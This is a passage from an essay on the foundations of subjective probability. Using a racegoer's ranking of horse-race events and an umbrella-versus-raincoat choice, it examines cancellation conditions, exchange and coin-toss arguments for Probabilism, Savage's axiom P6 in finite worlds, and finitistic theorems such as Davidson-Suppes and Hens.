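| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 7 to 13 | n or n + 1 |
| 14 or more | between n − 1 and n + 1 |

The entry for 7 to 13 states relies on Marston Conder's 2005 computer work. For larger worlds, Simon Marshall found a construction that raises the lower bound from n − 1 to n for every prime n above 131 that meets a certain arithmetical condition. The condition holds for 1,725 of the 1,842 primes between 132 and 16,000. A 2005 review of Conder and Slinko's paper gives their amended conjecture, that f(n) = n for every n from 7 upwards. Whether f(7) is 7 or 8 was an open problem when Slinko last revised his survey in 2008, and it still seems to be open.

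Slinko reads f as a measure of rationality. Suppose someone offers the racegoer sets of exchanges between bets. The larger a set has to be before his preferences about the separate exchanges mislead him, the more rational he is. On this reading, f(n) is how rational an agent has to be to evaluate every set of exchanges correctly in a world with n states. The bounds then imply that an agent with a fixed capacity will eventually misjudge some sets as the number of states grows. Someone who can reliably hold four comparisons in mind at a time can handle any five-state ranking, but not every six-state one.

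I'd treat "can keep in order" with caution even for five states. By additivity, only comparisons between events with no horse in common matter. There are 121 of these, which make about 8.5 million sets of four comparisons, and the racegoer's four would not seem odd to him when he made them. But once a ranking is complete, a person with a computer can check it without going through the sets one by one. The computer searches for five numbers that satisfy the 31 inequalities between neighbouring events, and either finds some or establishes that there are none. Ten states would require ten numbers and 1,023 inequalities, which is still routine, but forming a complete ranking of that size is hard, as Suppes found in his experiments.

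### Four exchanges and a fee

A ranking isn't obviously faulty just because no probability fits it. The racegoer might say that he never wanted a probability, and ask how his ranking harms him.

Suppose he holds four bets that pay $1 each, on {1,3}, {1,4}, {3,4} and {2,5}. He considers {4} likelier than {1,3}, so he should be willing to pay a small fee, say one cent, to swap the bet on {1,3} for a bet on {4}. The same goes for the other three rows of the earlier table. The swaps change his winnings as follows.

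| Gives up | Receives | 1 wins | 2 wins | 3 wins | 4 wins | 5 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,3} | {4} | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| {1,4} | {2,3} | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| {3,4} | {1,5} | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| {2,5} | {1,3,4} | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Total** | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the exchanges he stood to win $2 if horse 1, 3 or 4 won and $1 if horse 2 or 5 won. The same is true afterwards, except that he is four cents poorer.

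Icard (2016), in *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability*, argues in this way that comparative judgements should be representable by a probability. One package of acts *dominates* another if it leaves the person better off in every state. In the example, keeping the original four bets dominates paying a fee to exchange them. Icard proves that the acts a person prefers leave her systematically open to dominance if and only if no probability represents her judgements.

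The "only if" half matters as much as the other, because an argument that counted against every ranking would be useless. It holds for exchanges because, if some probability agrees with a person's ranking, every exchange of a less likely event for a more likely one has a positive expected gain before fees. The total of several such exchanges also has a positive expected gain, so it can't be zero in every state. If each fee is smaller than the expected gain from its exchange, she makes a net gain in at least one state.

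The money pump inspired Icard's argument. In a money pump, someone who prefers f to g, g to h and h to f pays for a series of trades that leaves them with the option they started with. Icard calls his own argument importantly different. One difference is that the racegoer's preferences contain no cycle. The racegoer never gets back a bet he gave up, only a set of bets with the same total payoff. The argument also doesn't need the prices at which he would buy and sell bets, which Dutch book arguments for numerical credences rely on.

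The argument depends heavily on the assumptions that he will pay something for each exchange and that someone who would make each exchange separately will make all four together.

On the first, the racegoer has an escape. Suppose his credences in the five horses are 1/24, 2/24, 5/24, 6/24 and 10/24. Each of the four comparisons is then a tie: {4} and {1,3} both have probability 6/24, {2,3} and {1,4} both have 7/24, {1,5} and {3,4} both have 11/24, and {1,3,4} and {2,5} both have 12/24. These credences never reverse his ranking of any two events, but they make some of his strict comparisons ties. He could therefore say that he picks {4} over {1,3} out of habit, as one might always take the left-hand of two identical cups, and that he wouldn't pay a cent for it. He would then never lose money, and every choice he made between bets on the race would maximise expected utility.

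A probability *almost agrees* with a ranking if it never reverses the ranking but may turn some strict comparisons into ties. Such a probability exists exactly when there is no *arbitrage*, which Slinko defines as a set of exchanges that the agent welcomes but that together lose money in every state, even before fees. The racegoer has an almost agreeing probability, so nobody can make him lose money without charging fees, but he has no agreeing probability. The absence of arbitrage therefore does not imply an additive representation, as Slinko says. He still thinks that a fully rational agent cannot accept a set of exchanges that sums to zero, because each exchange was supposed to be an improvement.

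An agent with five states can put the trouble down to habit, because every additive ranking of five states without ties has at least an almost agreeing probability, a result that *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) credits to Fishburn. This fails with six states. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg gave an example of a six-state ranking that allows arbitrage, and Conder and Slinko found by computer that there are 5,202 such rankings. An agent with one of them can't blame habit, because no probability even almost agrees with his ranking.

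### Are cancellation conditions demands of reason?

They pass both of Suppes's tests for a pure axiom of rationality. If a ranking satisfies them, it still does when we remove some of the states, and they follow from the existence of an agreeing probability. Unlike P6, they are also conditions the racegoer can meet by changing his ranking. He can reverse any one of the four comparisons, as long as he keeps the rest of the ranking in order. In particular, he can put {2,5} back above {1,3,4}.

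But completeness passes the same tests, so passing them isn't enough. The conditions also lack the immediate appeal of transitivity. Conder and Slinko call them "rather unnatural and complicated" in their usual form. Snow points out that Scott gave no reason why anyone would want to count how often each state appears on each side. If the only reason is that an agreeing probability requires it, the argument for Probabilism is circular.

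The exchanges give a separate reason for the four-comparison condition, but only to someone who accepts the second assumption, about making exchanges together. The LessWrong commenter's urn tests that assumption. If the commenter exchanges a bet on green for one on red, and a bet on "red or blue" for one on "green or blue", the changes again total zero for every colour, because each pair of bets always pays $1. The commenter can plausibly reply that a bet on green has unknown odds when held alone but not when held with a bet on "red or blue", so the values of the separate bets don't determine the value of the pair. The racegoer can give the same reply. The exchange argument therefore supports the four-comparison condition about as well as it supports additivity, and it would be strange to accept the argument for two comparisons but reject it for four.

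Snow offers a version without fees. Someone is shown several pairs of events and picks one from each pair, trying to get as many picks as possible to come true. From the four rows above, the racegoer picks {4}, {2,3}, {1,5} and {1,3,4}. If he also agrees that he expects more of his picks to come true than of the events he left out, he is certainly wrong, because the two numbers are equal whichever horse wins. Snow doesn't call this irrational. He says that the racegoer's beliefs have served him badly at a real task, and that this is less dramatic than a Dutch book. The racegoer can still decline to say anything about the four picks taken together.

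I think Snow's other argument goes further because it starts from how people compare compound events. Someone who judges {2,3} likelier than {1,4} presumably thinks that horse 2's advantage over horse 1 outweighs horse 4's advantage over horse 3. On this reading, the racegoer's comparisons imply the following.

1. {1,5} beats {3,4}, so the advantage of {1} over the impossible event is greater than that of {3,4} over {5}.
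2. {1,3,4} beats {2,5}, so the advantage of {3,4} over {5} is greater than that of {2} over {1}.
3. {2,3} beats {1,4}, so the advantage of {2} over {1} is greater than that of {4} over {3}.
4. {4} beats {1,3}, so the advantage of {4} over {3} is greater than that of {1} over the impossible event.

The list ends where it began. The racegoer's ranking of events has no cycle in it, but his ranking of advantages does, and he should feel the same discomfort that Savage reports about cycles in preference. He can deny that he has any views about advantages. But then it is hard to see how he arrived at his opinions about compound events, unless he made them up one at a time. (Ruling out such cycles excludes this ranking. Snow adds a further assumption about sets of events to get all the cancellation conditions.)

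Snow nevertheless denies that any conditions of this kind could be required both for agreement with a probability and by rationality, because there are other orderly ways to rank events. In *possibility theory*, an event is as plausible as its most plausible state, so adding a less plausible state does not change its plausibility. This violates additivity. But if the states have probabilities in the proportions 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, one can translate every probability comparison into a possibility comparison and back, and Snow concludes that if either way of ranking is reasonable, so is the other. That may be right about rankings as a way of recording beliefs, but it gives much less support to the racegoer, who bets according to a ranking that is not a translation of any probability.

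An agent with limited time may compare only a few pairs of events, which makes the demand lighter. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) discusses a theorem that Fishburn proved in 1969 for strict rankings, which need not cover every pair of events. The theorem is that some probability respects every comparison the agent makes if and only if no list of her strict comparisons has every state occurring at least as often on the less likely side as on the likelier side. The racegoer would have met this condition if he had not compared {1,3,4} with {2,5}, since his original weights fit all his other comparisons.

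### Many probabilities for one ranking

When one probability agrees with a ranking in a finite world, usually many others do too, as in the choice between the umbrella and the raincoat. The tie in that ranking at least fixed the probability of a dry day. Now suppose there are three states, and an agent ranks the events without ties, from least to most likely, as the impossible event, {1}, {2}, {3}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} and the certain event. Here are two probabilities that agree with this ranking.

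| | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Someone offers her a bet for $0.40 that pays $1 if state 3 occurs. If she values money in proportion to its amount, her expected gain is 2 cents under the first probability and minus 3 cents under the second, so she should buy the bet under the first and refuse it under the second.

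The ranking allows any probability for state 3 above 1/3, because state 3 is the likeliest of the three, and below 1/2, because {1,2} is likelier still. The probabilities that agree with the ranking form the inside of a triangle with corners (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) treats a ranking this way, as a special type of *credal set*, which is a convex set of probabilities. In a convex set, any average of two members is also a member.

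Adding states doesn't make the agreeing probability unique if the ranking has no ties. In the racegoer's original ranking, before the swap, the smallest gap between two neighbouring events was 1. He could have changed each horse's weight by anything less than 0.2 without reversing any comparison, since five such changes add up to less than 1. The same holds for any finite ranking without ties, because there is always a smallest gap. An agent can therefore have a unique agreeing probability only if she finds some events exactly equally likely. If she considers {1} exactly as likely as {2}, and {3} exactly as likely as {1,2}, her credences must be 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. But P1 to P5 don't require her to find any two events equally likely, and it is hard to see why a rational agent would have to.

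## Adding coin tosses to a finite world

A fair coin adds exact ties that a ranking of events may otherwise lack. If an agent thinks a coin is fair, she considers all sequences of n tosses equally likely, which gives her 2ⁿ equally likely events to compare other events with. Even a few tosses can settle a decision. Given her ranking of the weather, the woman at the front door should take the raincoat over the umbrella if her probability for a downpour is above 1/8, but that ranking is consistent with any probability below 1/4. The probability of three heads in a row is 1/8, so she only has to judge whether a downpour is more likely than that.

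### Savage's coin

Savage thought de Finetti's assumption of equally likely events would be acceptable if the world contained a coin that the agent firmly believed to be fair for runs of any length, though he called such a coin "a considerable idealization". His defence of P6 doesn't require the agent to believe that the coin is fair, only that every sequence of n tosses is improbable enough when n is large. If the agent would rather bet on C than on B, they will then still prefer C to a bet that wins if either B happens or the coin produces a given sequence of heads and tails, whichever sequence is chosen.

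In the umbrella problem, with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the closest unequal events differ by 0.1. Four tosses of a fair coin are enough, because each sequence has a probability of 1/16, which is below 0.1. With a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, it takes 22 tosses to bring the probability of the most likely sequence, all heads, below 0.1.

But four tosses also add new events to her world. "Downpour and four heads" has a probability of 0.2/16 = 0.0125, and she would rather bet on it than on nothing. No partition built from the weather and four fair tosses is fine enough for this comparison, because even the least likely states have a probability of 0.0125. Six tosses are enough for it, since even "dry" with one particular sequence has a probability of only 0.5/64, or about 0.008. But they also create the same problem for "downpour and six heads". Each comparison needs only finitely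 many tosses, but P6 covers all comparisons, and no finite number of tosses is enough for all of them. P6 therefore requires a coin that she can always toss again.

Savage's argument assumes that the agent can rank events that combine weather and coin tosses, and that this larger ranking satisfies P1 to P5. It doesn't assume numerical credences or expected utility. But someone who rejects additivity for weather alone has no reason to accept it for weather and coins together.

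### Counting tickets

Suppose we can toss the coin only a fixed number of times. Ten tosses give N = 1,024 equally likely sequences, or *tickets*. By additivity, any k tickets are together as likely as any other k. Let the *count* of an event E be the largest number of tickets that are together no more likely than E, and let v(E) be the count divided by N.

How close is v to a probability? Take two events A and B that have no state in common, with counts a and b.

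1. Some a tickets are no likelier than A, and b other tickets are no likelier than B. An exercise in Savage's book shows that additivity allows us to combine such comparisons when A and B don't overlap. So a + b tickets are no likelier than "A or B".
2. Any a + 1 tickets are likelier than A, and any b + 1 tickets are likelier than B. By the same reasoning, a + b + 2 tickets are likelier than "A or B". (If there aren't that many tickets, the count of "A or B" can't exceed a + b + 1 anyway.)
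3. The count of "A or B" is therefore either a + b or a + b + 1.

So v is additive for disjoint events to within 1/N. Savage proves a slightly looser version for tickets that are only nearly equal.

The errors add up slowly. With m states, the states' counts together fall short of N by at most m − 1. The woman's credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give counts of 512, 307 and 204, which leaves one ticket over. If we assign the leftover tickets to any of the states, we get a genuine probability that differs from v by at most (m − 1)/N for any event. To keep this bound within one in a million for ten states, N has to be at least nine million, which takes 24 tosses.

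This is encouraging for a bounded agent, because she can find a state's ticket count by repeated halving, starting with whether a downpour is likelier than heads on the first toss. With 1,024 tickets this takes ten questions for each state. Ten states therefore take 100 questions, far fewer than the 523,776 pairs of events they make. But the guarantee also assumes that her ranking of all events made from weather and tosses is complete and additive. Three kinds of weather and ten tosses make 3,072 states and 2³⁰⁷² events, so she can't check that assumption by going through the events.

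### The racegoer tosses a coin

The tickets create a problem for the racegoer, who ranks {4} over {1,3}, {2,3} over {1,4}, {1,5} over {3,4}, and {1,3,4} over {2,5}. No probability over the five horses agrees with all four comparisons.

Let k₁ to k₅ be the counts of the single horses. The count of a two-horse event is the sum of its horses' counts or one more, and the count of {1,3,4} is at most two more than the sum of its horses' counts. The counts on the less likely side therefore add up to at least 2k₁ + k₂ + 2k₃ + 2k₄ + k₅, and those on the likelier side add up to at most 4 more than that sum. So the differences in the four rows add up to at most 4 tickets. No difference is negative, because a likelier event can't have the lower count, so each of his four comparisons is a tie to within 4 tickets.

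With 1,024 tickets, this means swapping a $1 bet on {1,3} for one on {4} is worth less than half a cent to him, if he values bets on tickets in proportion to their chances. He should refuse to pay one cent for it, so the fees in the exchange argument would have to be smaller.

Adding coin tosses gives the racegoer useful numbers but does not rule out his ranking. Credences of 1/24, 2/24, 5/24, 6/24 and 10/24 give the same count on both sides of every row (256, 298, 469 and 512). He can claim both these counts and four strict preferences that are too slight to show up with 1,024 tickets. More tosses would shrink the possible differences but would not prove that they are zero.

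A stronger assumption about the coin rules out the ranking exactly, and it takes only two tosses. Suppose he thinks that the four results are equally likely whichever horse wins, so that "horse 1 wins and two heads" is exactly as likely as "horse 1 wins and two tails", and so on. He may choose one of these bets:

| Result of the tosses | The first bet wins on | The second bet wins on |
|---|---|---|
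| Heads, heads | {4} | {1,3} |
| Heads, tails | {2,3} | {1,4} |
| Tails, heads | {1,5} | {3,4} |
| Tails, tails | {1,3,4} | {2,5} |

He must prefer the first bet in each row. If "{4} and two heads" were no more likely than "{1,3} and two heads", the same would hold for the other three results, and together they would make {4} no more likely than {1,3}. By additivity, he must therefore prefer the first bet overall. But whichever horse wins, both bets win on the same number of results. If horse 1 wins, for example, each bet pays on two results. By additivity again, he must be indifferent between the bets. So no additive ranking of races and tosses together contains his ranking of the horses.

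The same method works for any failed cancellation condition. If the condition has m comparisons, counting repeats, m tickets are enough. The racegoer holds a single bet, and the coin determines which pair of events matters. Unlike the exchange argument, this argument involves no fees and doesn't assume that someone who would make each exchange separately will make all of them together.

The urn commenter can still resist, but he has to deny that preferences about the separate branches settle the preference about the combination. Suppose heads gives him a choice between betting on red and betting on green, and tails gives him a choice between "green or blue" and "red or blue". He prefers the first option in each case, but the bet combining his preferred options has the same chance of winning as the bet combining the other two, whichever ball is drawn. So the coin strengthens the case for Probabilism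 mainly against someone who already accepts additivity.

### How many tosses fit in a finite universe

Suppose the universe has at most M possible configurations. A run of n tosses has 2ⁿ possible results. If these results are different ways the world might be, each needs at least one configuration of its own, so n can be at most log₂ M. Even if M were a 1 followed by a million zeros, the longest run would have about 3.3 million tosses.

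An agent who knows this limit can imagine a longer run, but she is certain that it will not take place. Its results are therefore null events, and splitting a state with null events doesn't make it any less likely. So P6 fails however large M is.

The limit hardly matters for decisions, since twenty-four tosses already gave an accuracy of one in a million for ten states. On LessWrong, scmbradley suspected that something like Savage's theorem would hold in large enough finite worlds. That is true of probabilities if we accept an error of (m − 1)/N and the axioms hold for weather and tosses together.

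### Prizes that are lotteries

In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann added the chance device to the prizes without changing the states. *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) describes this set-up with horses and roulette wheels. There are finitely many states, one for each horse that might win. An act assigns each horse a roulette wheel with known chances, and a spin of the winning horse's wheel determines the prize.

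Anscombe and Aumann assume that the agent maximises expected utility when the chances are known, whether a wheel gives ordinary prizes or acts as prizes. They also assume that one act is at least as good as another if its prize is at least as good whichever horse wins, and that it doesn't matter whether the race or the spin comes first. The agent's probability that a horse will win is then the chance p at which she is indifferent between a bet on that horse and a spin that wins the same prize with chance p.

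The umbrella problem shows why these numbers must add up to 1. Suppose the woman spins a wheel with three equal slots, which give her a bet on "dry", "drizzle" or "downpour", all for the same prize. The prize has a utility of 1 and no prize has a utility of 0. Since she maximises expected utility on the wheel, the gamble is worth one third of the sum of her three probabilities. If the weather comes first and the wheel second, exactly one slot wins whatever the weather is, so she has a one-in-three chance of the prize. The gamble is therefore worth 1/3, and her three probabilities add up to 1.

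Fishburn's version, now standard, replaces the assumption of expected utility with axioms on preference. The main one is *independence*. Suppose one wheel gives f with chance α and otherwise h, and another gives g with chance α and otherwise h. She should prefer the first wheel exactly when she prefers f to g. If her preferences also satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and the comparison horse by horse, and she isn't indifferent to everything, then she maximises expected utility. Her probability is unique even with only two states, and her utility is unique apart from its zero and unit.

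The theorem holds for finitely many states and yields a single probability, which the ranking alone could not do. It no longer needs P6, but it still needs infinitely many acts. Independence and continuity refer to every chance α between 0 and 1, so the set of prizes must be infinite. Using a wheel with N equal slots instead would bring us back to counting tickets.

The theorem also requires us to assume more than Savage's coin does. Its original form assumes that people should maximise expected utility when chances are known, and extends that norm to horse races and the weather. The cautious man who judges acts by their worst consequence can reject the norm even when chances are known. Fishburn's version lets him examine independence separately, but the urn commenter will reject that axiom. He may be indifferent between green and blue but prefer to let a fair coin choose between them, because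 the coin makes his chance of winning 1/3 whatever the mix of colours. As Bastianello and Vergopoulos explain, David Schmeidler weakened independence to allow such preferences, and the resulting measure of belief need not be additive.

Bastianello and Vergopoulos also prove their own theorem, in which the wheel is part of the state. Their acts are bets with a single prize, so they do not need to assume expected utility. But they assume that the agent ranks bets on the wheel by the wheel's known probabilities, which is already Probabilism for the wheel. They then derive a probability for the horses. The wheel must again be infinitely rich.

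### Acts that nobody can perform

Before the coin tosses, the woman had 125 acts. With ten tosses and the same five consequences, she has 5³⁰⁷², a number with 2,148 digits, and Savage's axioms apply to all of them. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) points out that Savage's proof of his theorem no longer works if some acts with finitely many consequences, like these, are missing.

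Some of the acts are also impossible. For every consequence, Savage's theory includes a *constant act* that yields it in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, consider a traveller who chooses between a plane and a train. One consequence is arriving by plane, and its constant act yields that consequence even in a state where the airline cancels the flight and arriving by plane is impossible. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* makes the same objection, that Savage forces an agent to consider things she takes to be impossible.

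The coin bets themselves pose little problem here, because a dollar is a possible prize in any weather and after any sequence of heads and tails. The problem comes from measuring utilities, but Gaifman and Liu show that for acts with finitely many consequences, measuring them requires only two constant acts that the agent doesn't rate equally.

Their method works for Savage's example of a man finishing an omelet. His wife has already broken five good eggs into the bowl, and he must decide what to do with a sixth. A six-egg omelet is possible only if the sixth egg is good. Suppose he believes to degree 0.8 that it is, and let the two constant acts yield nothing (utility 0) and $5 (utility 1). He compares "a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, otherwise nothing" with "$5 if the egg is good and a certain coin event occurs, otherwise nothing". Suppose he is indifferent between them when the coin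 event has a chance of 3/4. The second act then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6, so the first does too, and the omelet's utility is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The method doesn't require him to say how much he would like a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg.

Gaifman and Liu also remove Savage's assumption that the union of an infinite sequence of events is always an event. Savage uses this assumption to divide an event into two equal halves. He makes the two parts larger and larger while a leftover part shrinks, and then takes the union of infinitely many stages. Gaifman and Liu avoid the infinite union by shrinking many leftover parts at once. Countably many events are then enough for P6 and a unique probability.

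Savage held that P6 implies de Finetti's assumption of equally likely events, but Gaifman and Liu show that this implication depends on infinite unions of events. Without them, P6 can hold in a world where no event has a probability of exactly 1/2. An agent in such a world has a precise probability for every event but doesn't think any coin is perfectly fair.

P6 still requires infinitely many events, so it excludes finite worlds. Gaifman and Liu also say that their agent is more realistic only in what it has to imagine. It still has unlimited powers of deduction and computation.

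### Natural and constructed states

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that Savage's axioms are more compelling when the states are given in the problem than when a theorist constructs them. Their example of given states is Ellsberg's single urn with balls of three colours. The three states and eight bets are all easy to imagine, and everyone eventually sees which colour is drawn.

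Their example of the second kind has two urns. One holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the other holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportion. A person bets on a colour from one urn, so four acts are available. To show that a preference for the known urn violates P2, a theorist has to define four states, one for each combination of colours drawn from the two urns, and then sixteen acts. The argument depends on the event "black from the first and red from the second, or the reverse". The person will never learn whether this event occurred, because she sees a ball from only one urn.

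They then apply this to a coin toss. Someone might rather bet on either side of a fair coin than on either party to win the US presidency in six years. To show that she violates P2, we have to ask her to consider the event "a Democrat and heads, or a Republican and tails". She may follow the reasoning and still decide that violating P2 is less irrational than making up a probability for a Democratic win.

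Part of this objection doesn't affect the racegoer. His twenty states aren't far-fetched, and he can find out which one has occurred by watching the race and tossing a coin twice. The objection does apply when each state must include what every available act would have led to. Gilboa and colleagues mention a president who must decide whether to go to war. He will see only the outcome of the choice he makes.

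Even with a real coin, tickets are open to the complaint about made-up numbers. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites", a title that means nothing to you, and ask whether all cydophines are abordites. With tickets, completeness requires you to judge whether this is more likely than three heads in a row, and then whether it is more likely than two. Ten such answers give a probability to three decimal places, although you have no evidence for it. Gilboa and colleagues would rather give up completeness or P2 in such cases. They concede that the usual substitutes, such as sticking with a default or preparing for the worst case, are not perfectly rational either.

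So the ticket method is most convincing for someone who has grounds for her answers and needs only a few of them. The woman can look at the clouds and compare a downpour with three heads in a row. If she can't compare it with 203 tickets out of 1,024, and her choice doesn't depend on the answer, she seems to have no reason to invent one.

### Small worlds inside a grand one

A Bayesian may reply that the coin was already part of the woman's world and that her three-state model leaves it out. Savage's account of small worlds makes this reply precise. He imagines, "tongue in cheek", a *grand world* whose states settle everything that matters to a person. A state of a small world is then an event in the grand world, so "downpour" includes every possible run of coin tosses on a wet day. If P6 holds in the grand world, there is a unique probability over its events, which fixes the probabilities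 of the three kinds of weather.

Consequences change as well, because a consequence in the small world is an act in the grand world, with uncertain results of its own. In Savage's example, a man called Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. These look like sure things, but the value of the convertible depends on whether Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm.

This makes it risky to infer probabilities from bets in a small world. Suppose the prize is a new umbrella, which is worth 6 to the woman in a downpour and 3 in drizzle. If her credence is 0.2 in a downpour and 0.3 in drizzle, a bet on a downpour is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 to her and a bet on drizzle is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. She therefore bets on the downpour, although she thinks drizzle is more likely. Money is a safer prize, but what it will buy is also uncertain.

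Probabilities are also hardest to justify in the grand world. In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) do not object to probabilities on a limited set of states, especially when the agent has met similar problems before. But the states of a grand world already describe any evidence the agent could ever gather, so her initial probabilities must precede all of that evidence, which leaves her nothing to base them on. If the grand world has finitely many states, P6 fails there too.

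### Preferences that could be extended

A more modest reply requires only that the agent's preferences can be coherently extended to a full set that satisfies all the axioms. She doesn't need to have any view about long runs of tosses. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) comes close to this reply when it defends Savage's huge set of acts as harmless, on the grounds that we can add options without having to change the original preferences.

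The racegoer shows that this isn't always so. Once two fair tosses are added, he must change his ranking of the horses to make the larger ranking complete and additive. But Gaifman and Liu state a theorem that supports the reply for rankings that have an agreeing probability. Any such ranking of finitely many states can be extended to a countably infinite world where P6 holds, without changing any original comparison. They construct the extension by repeatedly splitting the states, much as extra coin tosses would.

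Conversely, if a ranking is part of a larger one that satisfies P1 to P6, the larger ranking has an agreeing probability, which also agrees with the part. So a complete ranking of finitely many events can be extended to one that satisfies P1 to P6 if and only if it has an agreeing probability. By Scott's theorem, this is equivalent to satisfying every cancellation condition. Defining rational rankings as extendable ones therefore assumes Probabilism.

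The two-toss bet gives an independent reason to want extendability. Somebody could offer the racegoer this bet this afternoon, and he can't fit it into his ranking without giving up a strict comparison or additivity. It would be odd for him to avoid this by declining to compare the two combined bets, since he has a firm preference in each of the four rows and the coin only decides which row counts.

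However, extendability doesn't restore uniqueness. If the woman has no opinion on whether a downpour is likelier than three heads in a row, a downpour is likelier in some extensions of her ranking but not in others. The coat maximises expected utility in the first kind and the umbrella in the second, and both kinds satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

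## Theorems that allow finitely many states

Savage's theorem and the coin both use events to measure beliefs, so they require a large supply of events. Several other theorems use prizes instead. A woman who can't divide a downpour into smaller events may still be able to say how much extra money on a dry day would make up for losing a dollar in a downpour, and that exchange rate depends on how likely she thinks each kind of weather is. These theorems can therefore work with only a few states, but each requires its own structure axiom.

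### Five equally spaced prizes

Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, wanted a theory that they could test on people. They objected that earlier theories required infinitely many choices, though "no one can ever compare an infinite list of alternatives". Their own theory uses finitely many prizes and only asks people to compare two options, each paying one prize if a given event occurs and a different prize if it doesn't. Davidson and Suppes never offer a prize for certain, because people may like or dislike gambling as such, which would distort any comparison between a gamble and a sure thing.

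Suppose there are five prizes, named 0 to 4 from worst to best. These numbers are only names so far. The measurement follows a plan of Ramsey's and has three steps.

1. Find an event in which the woman's credence is one half. Heads on a coin toss qualifies if, for any two of the prizes, she doesn't mind which comes with heads and which with tails.
2. Use the coin to compare the gaps between prizes. If she is indifferent between "4 on heads, 1 on tails" and "3 on heads, 2 on tails", the step from 3 to 4 is worth as much to her as the step from 1 to 2. Suppose she is also indifferent between "3 or 0" and "2 or 1", and between "4 or 0" and "3 or 1". All four gaps are then equal, and the names of the prizes can serve as their utilities.
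3. Use the prizes to measure other events. Suppose she is indifferent between "4 in a downpour, otherwise 1" and "0 in a downpour, otherwise 2". If she swaps the first option for the second, she loses 4 units in a downpour and gains 1 unit otherwise. Her credence s in a downpour must therefore satisfy 4s = 1 − s, so s = 1/5.

With only four prizes, step 2 allows just one comparison, "3 or 0" against "2 or 1", which doesn't measure the gap between 1 and 2. With five or more prizes, Davidson and Suppes prove that the credences are unique and that the utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

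With three kinds of weather, the measurement takes sixteen indifferences, which is a light task for a bounded agent. Ten are needed to test the coin on every pair of prizes, and three to compare the gaps. The weather takes only three more because each question measures both an event and its complement.

However, the prizes have to be equally spaced in utility. The five consequences in the umbrella table are not, since their utilities are 0, 4, 5, 8 and 10. Adding prizes at the six missing levels, for eleven in total, would fix this if suitable prizes exist. Suppes reports that equal spacing was manageable in some controlled experiments at Stanford, but he calls it "not realistic in general".

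The number of prizes also limits the credences the method can measure. Five prizes allow steps of at most 4 units, which leaves thirteen possible values: 0, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 2/5, 3/7, 1/2 and their counterparts above one half. Measuring a credence of 0.3 in drizzle requires a gain of 3 units to offset a loss of 7, which takes at least eight prizes. One axiom requires every event to be measurable with the available prizes, so with five prizes the theory doesn't apply to someone with that credence.

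A bigger problem is that the credences need not be additive. The axioms compare bets on two different events only when one includes the other. They therefore allow the woman a credence of 1/5 in a downpour, 1/4 in drizzle and 3/7 in rain, although 1/5 and 1/4 add up to 9/20. They couldn't require 9/20, because it isn't one of the thirteen values. Her credence in a dry day is then 4/7, and her credences in the three kinds of weather add up to 143/140. The theorem gives every event a unique number in a finite world, but it doesn't establish Probabilism. Davidson and Suppes knew this and took their result to show that there is no conceptual obstacle to a non-additive subjective probability.

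### Prizes without gaps

Equal spacing is unnecessary if the prizes include every sum of money between two limits, down to any fraction of a cent. An act assigns a sum to each state, so there are infinitely many acts even with three states.

Suppose there are at least three states, and the agent's ranking of these acts is complete and transitive. Suppose also that she prefers more money in every state, obeys the sure-thing principle, and has *continuous* preferences, which means that a strict preference survives any small enough change in the sums. *A unified derivation of classical subjective expected utility models through cardinal utility* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) explains that we can then value each act by adding up one term per state, V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + …, where x₁ is the money she gets in state 1, and so on.

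This already excludes the racegoer's ranking. If he had such preferences, each horse would add a fixed weight to the value of any $1 bet that included it (V₁(1) − V₁(0) for horse 1), and he would rank events by their total weights. Dividing the weights by their sum would give a probability that agrees with his ranking, but no such probability exists. So the cancellation conditions, which look contrived when there is only one prize, follow from the sure-thing principle and continuity once the prizes are divisible.

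The terms still mix belief with taste. The weights of dry, drizzle and downpour might be in the ratio 5:3:2 for bets of $1 and 5:4:1 for bets of $100. Both sets of weights rank the eight events the same way, so P4 allows this pattern, but we then have two candidates for her credences.

Hens (1992), in *A Note on Savage's Theorem with a Finite Number of States*, excludes it with a new axiom about the *certainty line*, the set of acts that pay the same sum in every state. The *marginal rate of substitution* between two states is the rate at which the agent would give up money in one for a little more in the other. Hens assumes that preferences are smooth, so that very small trades have a definite rate. The axiom then requires the rate between any two states to be the same everywhere on the certainty line.

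Suppose the woman has $50 whatever the weather. She would give up at most 5 cents in a downpour to gain 2 cents on a dry day, and at most 3 cents in a downpour to gain 2 cents in drizzle. Under Hens's axiom she would accept the same rates if she had $5,000 instead. Her credences in dry, drizzle and downpour must then be in the ratio 5:3:2, so they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

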